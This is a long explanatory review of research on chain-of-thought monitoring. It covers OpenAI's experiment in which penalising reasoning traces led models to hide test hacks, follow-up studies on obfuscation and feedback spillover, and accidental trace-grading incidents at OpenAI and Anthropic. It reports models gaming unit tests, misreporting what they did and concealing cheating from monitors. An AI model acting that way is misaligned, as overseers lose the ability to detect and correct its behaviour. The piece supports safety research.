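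In one trace, the model calculated how many weeks of babysitting would pay for a phone. It filled the text with fragments of computer code and words from several languages, but it wrote every step in plain English. The phone cost $800, a trade-in was worth $240, and earning the remaining $560 at $80 a week would take seven weeks. The model seemed to have learned to ignore the nonsense around its calculations. The researchers found the same pattern in almost all of their examples.

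They also rewarded models for moving away from their original word probabilities, which should encourage a private notation. The models often solved the problem legibly and then added long strings of repeated punctuation, which earned the extra reward without changing the reasoning.

These experiments used unusually strong pressure on very small models. The arithmetic runs produced little or no nonsense when the temperature was 1.3 or when there was no extra reward for variety. But in longer training on a broader set of mathematics problems, a temperature of 1.5 was enough to produce nonsense, and some remained even when the researchers returned the temperature to a normal level for testing. The results make it plausible that meaningless text can persist through a model's training. They don't rule out that a much larger model could learn to reason in text that people can't read.

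None of these studies has shown that illegible text helps models reason. A more decisive experiment would delete only the nonsensical words from a model's traces, fine-tune the model on the edited traces to get it used to their absence, and then measure its accuracy. The commenter who criticised Jose's cutting method gave a 90% probability that accuracy would drop by no more than 3% for any of the models in the study. Jose expected a larger drop for traces as illegible as o3's, because even capable models struggle to tell which words matter.

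## Rewarding or penalising the reasoning itself

Training that rewards only outcomes gives a model no direct reason to make its chain of thought look innocent, but scoring the chain of thought as well does. If a monitor can recognise a plan to cheat, developers could also use it to discourage cheating by lowering the reward when such a plan appears. The model may then stop writing the plan down and keep cheating.

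### Why the evidence can disappear before the behaviour

When developers score the trace as well as the result, the reward has two parts:

total reward = output reward + trace reward

The output reward depends only on what the model finally does, and the trace reward only on the text of the trace. Here the trace reward is a penalty for any talk of cheating that a monitor finds. Neither reward depends on whether the trace describes what the model did, so the model can increase each one separately.

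Suppose honest attempts at a programming task succeed 30% of the time, earning an average reward of 0.3. A hack always passes the tests and earns 1.0, but the monitor subtracts 0.5 if the trace mentions the hack.

| Behaviour | Output reward | Trace reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Open hack (the trace mentions it) | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hidden hack (the trace does not mention it) | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

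Training favours the hidden hack. Doubling the penalty to 1.0 lowers the open hack's total to 0, which makes honest work better than the open hack, but the hidden hack still earns 1.0. No penalty on the trace, however large, can change this, because the monitor has nothing to penalise in a trace that doesn't mention the hack. Training will keep favouring the hidden hack unless something else changes, for example if a better test catches the hack or the model becomes good enough to solve the task honestly.

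Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs in the model's attempts, so a high reward for hidden hacks has no effect until the model produces some. Until then, the penalty can look successful. A simple model of training multiplies each behaviour's share of attempts by e^(reward × t), where t is the amount of training, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The table below uses the larger penalty of 1.0 and assumes that hidden hacks start at 1% of attempts and that the monitor catches every open hack.

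| Training (t) | Honest work | Open hacks | Hidden hacks | Share of hacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 84% |
| 4 | 68% | 13% | 19% | 42% |
| 8 | 18% | 1% | 81% | 1% |

At t = 2, the model cheats less and does more honest work than it did at the start. By t = 8, it cheats in 82% of its attempts, and the monitor misses nearly all of this cheating. The share of attempts that trigger an alarm falls throughout, from 39% to 1%, so a developer who looked only at alarms might conclude that the training had worked.

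The timing depends heavily on how rare hidden hacks are at the start. If they made up 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, they would need about 3.3 more units of training to overtake honest work. If the model couldn't carry out the hack without writing about it, training would have no hidden hacks to reinforce.

### What a trace monitor caught at OpenAI

The best-known test of this problem is *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. The model that planned to "fudge" a verification function also comes from this paper. Baker and colleagues first measured how useful the trace was before anyone penalised it, using a frontier model, still in training, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini.

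The model worked as a programming agent. It received a code repository and had to add a feature or fix a bug so that all the unit tests passed. As it worked, it alternated between writing out its reasoning, opening files and editing them. Two copies of GPT-4o checked for signs that it was cheating on the tests. One saw only the agent's actions and final output, and the other also saw its reasoning.

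During the run, the agent discovered two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One called `exit(0)` to end the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised a `SkipTest` exception that made the testing software skip tests. Both leave a recognisable string in the code, so the researchers could find them with a text search and count how many instances each monitor had caught.

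| Monitor | `exit(0)` hacks caught | `SkipTest` hacks caught | Overall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

The monitor with the trace missed 5% of the hacks, and the one without it missed 40%. The monitor with the trace had slightly lower precision, but this comparison is less reliable because the text search recognised only the two widespread hacks. If a monitor correctly flagged any other kind of cheating, that counted as a false positive.

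The agent also cheated by writing empty placeholder functions where the tests were weak, recovering a reference solution from compiled files left in the environment, and building a fake version of the data library pandas to replace its checking functions. The monitor that read the trace flagged all of these, even though it was weaker at programming than the agent. This suggests that recognising a stated plan to cheat takes much less skill than devising one.

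The 95% figure applies to two simple hacks the researchers already knew about. Baker and colleagues say they came across few hacks the monitor hadn't flagged, but they did not search for them systematically. The comparison between the monitors is stronger evidence, since both were tested on the same hacks and differed only in access to the trace.

### What happened when the monitor's verdict entered the reward

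For the second experiment, the researchers trained a less advanced reasoning model in the same kind of programming environment. They made cheating easy by letting the model edit the tests and the testing software, although the prompt prohibited this. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid those edits. This measure missed some forms of cheating, such as writing the expected answers directly into the program, but inspection showed that editing the tests was the hack the model learned most easily.

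A baseline model rewarded only for passing the tests cheated more and more as training went on, and it wrote openly about the cheating in its reasoning. In one trace, it wrote that it could define a function to skip every test, and then it did so. By the middle of training, a GPT-4o monitor that read only the trace caught nearly all of the cheating.

The researchers then trained another copy that had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. This copy solved more tasks honestly than the baseline and cheated less often. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of its cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reproduces one of its traces, in which the model considers where a counter might be going wrong and proposes a fix. The model then replaces the test's check with a statement that does nothing.

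The penalty on the trace therefore did reduce cheating, but the monitor could no longer detect the cheating that remained. Although the baseline model cheated more, its developers would have known how it was cheating and could have fixed the tasks it was exploiting.

The paper also compared the penalty with using the same monitor to filter the finished model's outputs. The model generated solutions to a task until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. A filter discards the hacks it detects but does not make the undetected ones more common. In the numerical example, a filter applied at t = 0 would leave 60 honest solutions for every hidden hack, whereas training with the penalty eventually makes hidden hacks the most common behaviour.

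Early in training, the penalised model gave more genuine solutions than the filtered baseline, and hacks were no more common among its accepted solutions. About a quarter of the way through training, hacks began to rise quickly among the penalised model's accepted solutions, but they stayed rare among the baseline's. By the middle of training, the baseline was cheating so much that it often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 attempts. This uses a lot of compute, but the developer can at least see that something is wrong.

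Developers would usually find it hard to take the early benefit and stop before the hiding starts, because they couldn't tell when to stop. Baker and colleagues could see the turning point because they had built tasks in which they could detect cheating without the monitor. Developers usually want a monitor because they lack such a check. Without that check, a fall in alarms could mean less cheating or better-hidden cheating.

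The experiment gave the monitor only the trace, to isolate the effect of pressure on it. A monitor that also saw the model's edits could have noticed a gutted test, so the collapse shows that the trace lost its value as evidence, not that all monitoring would have failed. In the worst case, according to the paper, developers would have to rely on the model's actions, outputs and activations, as they did before reasoning models existed. The experiment also covered only simple hacks, and more elaborate ones may be harder to hide.

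OpenAI responded by advising developers not to put strong optimisation pressure on the traces of frontier models, and to use extreme caution even with light pressure. Developers also have other reasons to control the trace, such as keeping dangerous instructions out of a trace shown to users, even if the model then refuses the request. OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the trace for users, which leaves the original unconstrained. Where no such alternative exists, developers may have to accept a less capable or more expensive model to keep its trace informative, a trade-off known as the monitorability tax.

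### Repeating the experiment on open models

OpenAI's experiment used a private model and private training environments, so others could not check it directly. Researchers have since reproduced the effect on openly available models. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reports hidden hacking in two environments: a set of basic Python problems that the model could solve honestly, and a task in which only hacking earned a reward. The paper also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They still detected most of the hacking after the penalty had trained the model to fool the monitor by leaving the evidence out of its text.

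The fullest account of how the hiding develops comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained small Qwen models with 7 billion parameters on three tasks, each with a flaw in its scoring:

- In the Python task, the model saw two of the three tests for each problem, and only those two counted towards its reward. It could hardcode their answers instead of writing a general solution.
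- In the mathematics task, any negative number earned as much as the correct answer.
- In the third task, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. It earned the reward if the result was valid Lean, even if it was a trivial statement that had nothing to do with the original.

A second Qwen model monitored the traces, and the model being trained received a higher reward when the monitor judged that it was not hacking. On the Python task, hacking declined for about the first 400 of 1,500 training steps, but then the model learned to evade the monitor and went back to hacking. Someone who stopped checking during the decline would have thought the method had worked. OpenAI's experiment followed the same sequence.

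On the other two tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the model received no reward or penalty for its trace. The traces read like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, but the model then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the monitor to the reward made this worse. Both models may have hacked more readily than usual, because the researchers had fine-tuned the Python model on examples of hacking and used a mathematics prompt that hinted at the flaw. Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment had also produced misleading traces without a penalty, so researchers need a comparison run without the penalty to measure how much harm it did.

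The experiment also shows that a trace can look more complete while becoming less useful to a monitor. Anwar and colleagues had another model score the final traces for coverage, on the same 0-to-4 scale that Google DeepMind used. Adding the monitor to the reward raised coverage from 0.8 to 1.7 on the Python task and from 2.1 to 3.3 on the mathematics task, although the monitor became less accurate on both. Legibility stayed close to 4 throughout, so a developer who tracked only coverage and legibility would have missed the monitor's loss of accuracy.

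*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. After training against a monitor on the same kind of Python problems, one model hacked in 86.3% of its attempts. The monitor flagged only 1.4% of the hacks but 2.9% of the other attempts, so a flag was, if anything, weak evidence that the model had not hacked. The monitor's g-mean² score was about 0.014, far below the 0.25 expected from random guessing. The researchers chose this checkpoint because it hacked often and hid it well, and they wanted to test a method for repairing it, so the figures show a severe case rather than a typical one.

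Changing what the monitor measures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model six times, each time with one of two penalties. Both were based on how early in its trace the model had settled on its final answer, rather than on suspicious words. Settling early is suspicious because an easy hack is available from the start. In all six runs, the median score at the end of training was zero, the least suspicious value possible, yet three of the models cheated in 9% to 16% of their attempts and the other three in 88% to 94%. Runs with the same penalty differed only in their random seed, which determines the chance elements of training.

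Once a monitor's score is part of the reward, a good score shows that training has optimised the score. Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need to check behaviour with a measure that is not used in training. Their experiment, like OpenAI's, used tests on the code itself.

### Aligned, independent and conflicting rewards

Some rewards on the trace have not caused this kind of damage, and some models have failed to learn concealment even when their training rewarded it. Kaufmann and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2026. They classify a trace reward by its relation to the output reward, and use this to predict before training whether the trace will stay informative. Zhou and Tao cite this work as already capturing the general concern behind their own.

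The framework assumes that the model's traces initially reflect its important reasoning steps. The output reward then determines what reasoning the model has to do to reach a rewarded result, and the trace reward determines what it may write. Monitorability depends on whether an accurate description of that reasoning would also earn a high trace reward.

The two rewards are **in conflict** when the model can't earn both while honestly describing what it is doing. In the numerical example, the model earns most by hacking, but an honest account of the hack triggers the penalty. To get both rewards, the model must write reasoning that doesn't describe the hack. The framework predicts that monitorability will fall in such cases.

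They are **independent** if the model can satisfy the trace reward and still describe its reasoning accurately. For example, a model rewarded for writing in capital letters can still write that it plans to hack the tests. Monitorability is therefore predicted not to change.

They are **aligned** if the reasoning a model does to write a high-scoring trace also improves its output. Suppose a grader checks each step of a proof and rewards correct ones. The easiest way to write correct steps is to work them out, which also leads to a correct answer. The framework predicts that this will improve monitorability, or at least reinforce the model's habit of writing its reasoning down.

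This helps settle an older disagreement about process supervision, which means giving a model feedback on its intermediate steps as well as its final result. Many researchers regarded it as the safer way to train, and the research organisation Ought called it "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues pointed out that including a trace monitor in the reward is also process supervision, and that doing so had made their model harder to oversee. Both views can be right, because rewarding sound steps in a proof supports getting the proof right, whereas penalising any mention of a hack conflicts with an output reward that still favours hacking.

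### How well the predictions held up

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the framework in two environments. In one, a model had to put a backdoor (a hidden way to bypass security) into a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to track a coin's state through a series of flips, and the monitor looked for reasoning about that state. They combined each task with several trace rewards that they had classified in advance. They used both full reinforcement learning and a version in which the model adapts to feedback in its prompt.

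Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards were in conflict and stayed high when they were independent or aligned. This supports the framework's most useful prediction, that only some trace rewards are dangerous. It is weaker evidence that aligned rewards make a model easier to monitor, because scores that start high have little room to rise. Later work has tried to raise monitorability with rewards designed for that purpose.

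The coin task involves no misbehaviour. One of the conflicting rewards was a penalty on length, which led the model to abbreviate its reasoning until a reader could no longer be sure what the model was tracking. Rewarding or penalising the reasoning can therefore make it harder to follow even when there is no misbehaviour to conceal and nobody is trying to suppress signs of it.

Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to optimise than other rewards. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the models' strong default tendency to write their reasoning down, and suggest that it explains why some earlier models never learned to conceal their reasoning. As the numerical example shows, if hidden hacks are very rare at the start, a short training run may end before they become common, and the developer sees only the early improvement. A null result of this kind means that the pressure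 was too weak or too brief for that model, and doesn't show that the reward was safe.

The difficulty of the task matters too. Researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to carry out a side task while evading monitors of both its reasoning and its output, but it did not learn to reason about the side task unnoticed. Written reasoning helped with both the main task and the side task, so the model had a reason to write about the side task. OpenAI's experiment also put the two rewards in conflict, but its model could easily satisfy both because it only had to edit a test, which it could do without first explaining why.

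The findings that seemed inconsistent can therefore be sorted by whether the rewards conflict and whether the model can do the rewarded task without describing it.

| | The model can act without describing it | The model needs to write its reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewards in conflict** | Hidden hacking, as in OpenAI's experiment | Slow or failed learning, as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| **Rewards aligned or independent** | No added pressure to conceal | No added pressure to conceal |

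A model could write its reasoning in a form that the monitor doesn't recognise, so the outcome in the upper right cell is not guaranteed. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that process supervision has produced this kind of encoded reasoning in small experiments.

### Where the framework is hard to apply

Whether two rewards conflict depends on the model and the task as well as on the rewards. Suppose the model in the numerical example improves until its honest solutions always pass. Honest work then earns 1.0, as much as a hidden hack, and the model no longer has to choose between a truthful trace and a high reward. On a task that the model can't solve honestly, the same penalty fully conflicts with the output reward. A developer who applies one monitor across thousands of training tasks will probably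 have both kinds of task, and the proportion of each will change as the model learns.

To classify the tasks, the developer also needs to know which of them reward misbehaviour. That is easy in an experiment where the researchers planted the flaw, but in a real training run the most important flaws are those nobody has found. A developer who knew about them could repair the scoring, which would lower the output reward for hacking and remove the conflict without rewarding or penalising the trace. The framework is therefore more useful for ruling out clearly dangerous rewards, such as a penalty for mentioning hacks, than for certifying that a particular reward is safe.

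Training on a few conflicting tasks might also affect a model's behaviour on other tasks. Researchers trained two small Qwen models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions that leaked information the models were supposed to ignore. They rewarded answers that used the leak and penalised reasoning traces that revealed this. The models learned to use the leak without saying so. On a type of question left out of training, and on medical questions where a user stated a dangerous false belief, the models still gave the answer that the cue favoured, and a monitor flagged almost none of their traces.

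If concealment spreads like this in larger models, checking each task separately for conflict won't be enough. The evidence for this spread is still limited. The published graphs show the clearest examples from four training runs, and in some cases the effect was weaker or absent when the researchers rewrote the questions in ordinary prose. The models also didn't need written reasoning to use the leaks, so the result is weak evidence about hacks that take careful planning.

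The framework is less useful when nobody scores the trace. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and Lean experiments, rewarding only the output produced misleading traces. Kaufmann and colleagues focus on tasks where the model does its important reasoning in the trace, but a model can answer with a negative number without reasoning. Training can also put pressure on the trace indirectly through rewards on the final answer, or accidentally when a grader is given text it was never meant to score.

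## Training pressure that reaches the reasoning unintentionally

A developer who follows OpenAI's advice never to penalise the chain of thought may still change it unintentionally. Developers routinely train a model's final answers to be polite, safe and free of suspicious remarks, and the chain of thought can take on the same traits. A fault in the training software can also send the chain of thought to a grader meant to score only the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed such faults in 2026.

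### How a reward on the output reaches the trace

In November 2025, a team from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, published *Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT*. The team calls it feedback spillover when training on the output alone changes the trace, and derives two causes from the formula that reinforcement learning uses to update a model.

Suppose a model reads a prompt x, writes a trace z and then writes an output y. The reward has two parts that depend only on the output: T(y) for completing the task and P(y) for output that a monitor finds acceptable. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the change to the model's parameters is the average over many attempts of:

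[T(y) + P(y)] × [∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z)]

Here π(z | x) is the probability that the model writes this trace, and π(y | x, z) is the probability that it writes this output after the trace. Each ∇ term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that text more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which contain the monitor's reward:

- P(y) × ∇ log π(y | x, z) makes acceptable outputs more likely, which is what the developer wants.
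- P(y) × ∇ log π(z | x) makes a trace more likely if an acceptable output followed it.

The term with π(z | x) causes *conditional* feedback spillover. Suppose a model solves a task by looking up the stored answer, and a grader that sees only the output deducts one point if the output mentions the lookup. The output mentions it 60% of the time when the trace does, and 10% of the time when the trace doesn't. Traces that mention the lookup therefore lose 0.6 points on average, and the others lose 0.1. Both kinds of trace solve the task equally well, so training favours traces that don't mention the lookup by an average of half a point.

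This pressure lasts only while the output depends on how open the trace is. Once the model learns to keep the lookup out of its output whatever the trace contains, both kinds of trace earn the same reward. By then the open traces may already be rare, and the reward does nothing to make them more common again.

*Parametric* feedback spillover comes from the reward term the developer wants. As Korbak and colleagues had warned, training the output also changes the trace because the same parameters produce both. The size of this effect depends on how the model generalises, so a developer can't work it out from the rewards and has to measure it.

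### Experiments with penalties on the output

The same team had published early results in July 2025 as *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT*. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on text puzzles and penalised certain words or statements in its output. In the simplest puzzle, the model read which objects activate a detector and predicted whether a new object would activate it. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the output, and in some runs the word also disappeared from the trace. This shows that a penalty on the output can affect the reasoning, but a monitor loses little information if the model only replaces "detector" with another word.

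In the next experiment, the model had to find the size of the largest island in a grid of zeros and ones and submit its answer to a checking script that it could open and read. The researchers had added a random number to the stored answer, so an honestly computed answer always failed. The model could pass only by cheating, either by reading the stored answer in the script or by altering the script. When the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the name of the variable that held the answer, in the model's output, the phrase almost vanished from the reasoning trace as well. The model still read the variable and passed as often as before.

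To check that this did not depend on a single phrase, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether the output mentioned reading the script. They gave the judge only the short explanation that accompanied each command, not the command itself or the trace. Over training, the model wrote less about reading the script in both its output and its trace. In most attempts, it wrote in its output that it could not read the script while reading it in the same turn. The researchers did not see this in runs without the penalty.

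The judged runs passed 11 percentage points less often than the runs without a penalty. Concealment may interfere with the task, but a single longer run suggests that the model needed more practice. After 40,000 attempts instead of 10,000, it passed 87% of the time, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs, and the penalty the judge would have given its trace fell to 0.05. When a reader asked how hard it was to find a setting that produced the effect, the researchers replied that the two word penalties were the first they tried. They needed a few attempts at the judge's prompt before the penalty on the output worked properly.

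*Output supervision can obfuscate the CoT* repeats the script experiment with the larger Qwen3-8B and adds two more experiments, averaging ten runs for each result. In one of the new experiments, Qwen3-4B answered questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The researchers had chosen the correct options at random, so the model could find them only by using the hint. Penalizing the model for mentioning the hint in its output made it mention the hint much less often in its trace, though it kept using it.

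In the other addition, Qwen-14B factored the derivatives of polynomials. It normally expanded the derivative before factoring it, even though its prompt showed how to avoid this with the product rule. For example, the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2)² is 4x³ + 6x² − 6x − 4 when expanded, but the product rule leads directly to 2(x − 1)(x + 2)(2x + 1). When the researchers penalised the expanded form in the output, it also disappeared from the reasoning trace.

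A reader objected that the model had hidden nothing in this case. The monitor looked for an expanded derivative in the trace and found none because the model had not written one. The researchers agreed that the model's reasoning had changed greatly but that this was not obfuscation, and that their title might mislead people about it. The claim of obfuscation therefore rests on the script and the hints, where the researchers knew what the model had done because it could not have succeeded otherwise.

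In both those tasks, the model could act without writing about it. According to the paper, the results do not contradict earlier findings that models struggle to hide reasoning they need to do the task. The traces in its experiments left out steps the model didn't need to write, or claimed one method when the model had clearly used another.

### Two fixes and their costs

The team tested one fix for each cause of spillover. The first, called mind and face, uses one model (the mind) to write the trace and a separate model (the face) to read it and write the output. Training the face to sound acceptable can't change the mind's habits, because the two share no parameters. The idea comes from AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who originally called it "Shoggoth + Face". On its own, this fix leaves conditional spillover in place, because the mind still gets more reward when the face's output is acceptable.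 In the July experiments, a simplified version sometimes kept the word "detector" in the trace, but results varied widely between runs.

The second fix, reward targeting, deletes the term P(y) × ∇ log π(z | x) from the update. The trace then gets credit only for completing the task, while the output gets credit for both parts of the reward. In the lookup example, open and silent traces would get the same credit. Parametric spillover remains because the same parameters still produce both the trace and the output, so the team also tried the two fixes together.

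| Task | Effect of the output penalty on the trace | With both fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the script | The monitor finds fewer mentions of reading it | Spillover disappears and the training reward stays high |
| Factoring derivatives | The expanded derivative vanishes | Most of it returns, with the same training reward |
| Following hints | The model mentions the hint much less | Mentions stay near the level without a penalty, but the training reward is close to zero |

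The fixes worked well on two tasks and failed on the third. On the hint task, each fix alone also kept the hint visible to the monitor, but lowered the reward somewhat. The training reward combines success at the task with the penalty on the output, so a value near zero means that the model either mostly failed the task or solved it but lost the gain by mentioning the hint in its output, and a developer would accept neither result.

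Both fixes have drawbacks that small experiments don't measure. Mind and face requires a developer to train and run two models. Reward targeting withholds credit from reasoning that helps the model produce a safe answer. For example, if a model thinks carefully about whether a request is dangerous and then rightly refuses, only the refusal earns the reward. A reader of the July note suggested giving the trace and the output separate vocabularies so that habits would carry over less easily, but the team has not reported testing this.

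The paper concludes that output-based training generally causes spillover, and that training only on outputs is not a viable way to avoid obfuscation. The derivation supports the first claim as a tendency, since it applies to any model that uses the same parameters to write its trace and its output. The experiments don't show how large the effect is in a frontier model, where the penalised statements account for a tiny part of the reward.

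In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic considers this route plausible for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The model occasionally writes text that resembles its private reasoning in messages to users. Training that makes these messages more agreeable may therefore also affect the reasoning trace and make the model less likely to reveal secrets there.

Training signals other than rewards can also affect the chain of thought. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving its word probabilities away from those of the original model, and they usually apply it to every token. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to exploit flaws in a coding environment despite an explicit instruction not to. The model trained with the penalty wrote reasoning that did not match its actions, while the other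 model's reasoning remained faithful. This may be because the original model rarely writes about cheating, so the penalty makes the trained model less likely to write about it. The researchers call the work preliminary, and a difference between two runs could be due to chance.

### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) discloses that some graders could read reasoning traces that OpenAI had meant to keep from them. Graders are language models that read a record of an attempt and produce a score that contributes to its reward. The fault affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the fault when it scanned earlier training runs with a system it had built to automatically detect when training has graded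 a trace.

OpenAI shared a draft with Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and added information in response to its questions. Redwood's resulting assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, describes several comparisons that led OpenAI to conclude that the fault was unlikely to have done substantial damage.

OpenAI first compared scores from a grader that could read the reasoning trace with scores from one that couldn't. The two agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the trace and had slightly different prompts. If reading the trace hardly changes the score, the reward puts little pressure on the trace.

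The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability suite stayed fairly constant during the stages of training that the fault had affected. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the fault and found no effect on the score. It did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is only that its score held steady over time. In principle, the fault could have lowered the score while some other part of training raised it.

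OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded traces to see how much grading it takes to change them. In all but one of these experiments, it graded traces from more attempts than it had accidentally graded while training any affected model. The properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the trace sounded, did not change substantially.

### What OpenAI's tests could miss

Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. The evidence rules out a large, easily measured effect. It is much weaker evidence against small effects on rare statements, because each comparison has limits.

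If graders with slightly different prompts disagreed about 3% of the time, for example, an extra 1% of disagreement caused by the trace would be hard to detect. Redwood would have preferred OpenAI to publish the average difference in reward between graders with and without the trace, divided by the normal variation in reward during training. That ratio would directly measure how much of the training signal came from the trace.

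Redwood Research considers a hypothetical case in which GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned having power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and the grader marked down exactly those attempts. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which would fit a rate of 1%.) This could still be a lot of text. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood roughly guesses, the marked-down attempts would contain 150 million.

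The model might change only by learning, over the run, to stop mentioning such goals. OpenAI's comparisons would not show this, because the graders would still agree 99.9% of the time and the monitorability score, whose tests don't rely on a model volunteering its goals, would hold steady. OpenAI staff told Redwood that a grader was unlikely to have behaved like this, but could not share their reasons. OpenAI staff may also have read enough traces to know that the model never wrote such things. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the exposure taught the models to suppress this kind of admission.

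Even in this scenario, a monitor would probably still work for its main purpose. If the model attempted something harmful that required planning, the plan would still appear in its trace. But the developer would lose early evidence that the model has bad goals, and the chance to investigate before it acts. The model might also cause harm in ways that need no written reasoning, or pass its habits on to later models that train on its outputs.

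How reassuring this is depends partly on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer considered three ways of treating the information that OpenAI left out. If the reader assumes it all supports OpenAI's conclusion, the case looks very reasonable. If the reader ignores every claim made without evidence, the case is somewhat weaker, which is close to how the reviewer judged it. If the reader assumes that OpenAI selected its evidence to persuade, the case is not convincing.

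### Anthropic's exposed traces

Anthropic reported in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases, this code included preference models, which score how good a response seems. The affected episodes covered computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

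The problem also arose outside reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained the model on transcripts from earlier models, and some of the filters that selected these transcripts had access to the reasoning traces. Such a filter puts pressure on the reasoning without any reward, because it determines which examples of reasoning the new model learns from.

Anthropic revised the figures in its August 2026 risk report, which covers events up to 15 July. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new estimates of the share of training episodes with exposed traces: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. Redwood had earlier applied the 8% figure to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as well, which is far higher than the new estimate for Opus 4.6. The new estimates may be too low. Anthropic says it had previously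 believed almost all the leaks were gone, "only to discover additional sources of CoT leakage in further analysis".

The main sign of possible harm comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task while a monitor watches. Among attempts with long traces, earlier models almost never succeeded undetected, while Mythos Preview did so in about 3.8%. In April, Anthropic described this as a "modest but notable" improvement in the model's control of its trace. According to thezvi, Anthropic said in its August report that it now believes the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it has no evidence that the traces became less faithful.

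The SHADE-Arena result alone can't establish that the exposure was responsible. Mythos Preview is far more capable than Opus 4.6, and a more capable model may be better at secret tasks regardless of what its graders saw. Anthropic's other tests did not show the same change. On Minimal-LinuxBench, an internal test that also includes secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. It was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret in a long conversation.

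Training a copy of Mythos Preview without the error would show whether the exposure taught the model to hide its reasoning, but it would be very expensive. Because the error was limited to some areas, a cheaper test is to compare those areas with others. A reader of a Redwood post wondered whether the model's control over its reasoning trace differs between software engineering and the three areas named in April. If the exposure taught the model to hide its reasoning, the effect should be strongest in those three areas, unless it has spread to everything the model does.

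Anthropic tested for a different danger, that a model could encode hidden meanings in its choice of words. When the researchers replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, performance did not fall, so the reasoning on these problems doesn't depend on such meanings. But a paraphrase leaves out whatever the original left out, so the test can't detect the kind of omission that a grader with access to the trace would be most likely to encourage.

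Anthropic states that it has "little confidence" that any frontier model gives a complete and accurate picture of its reasoning, and its overall safety case relied little on complete traces. The safety case relied on the narrower claim that a model can't do long chains of dependent reasoning without some of it appearing in the text. Accidentally grading the reasoning threatens that claim much less than it threatens the hope that a model will mention things it doesn't need to write down.

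### Why the faults went unnoticed

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two earlier cases at Anthropic. Graders could see Claude Opus 4's traces, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Later, a separate technical error exposed the traces in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood argues that this error should have prompted Anthropic to rework its process, which might have prevented the problem in Mythos Preview.

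Redwood thinks that someone who read 100 random examples of what the reward code received would probably have found the larger fault. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random examples include none is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. At the revised rate of 5.1%, the chance is about 0.5%. But at Opus 4.6's revised rate of 0.2%, a reader would miss the fault 82% of the time, and at a rate of 0.01%, they would almost always miss it.

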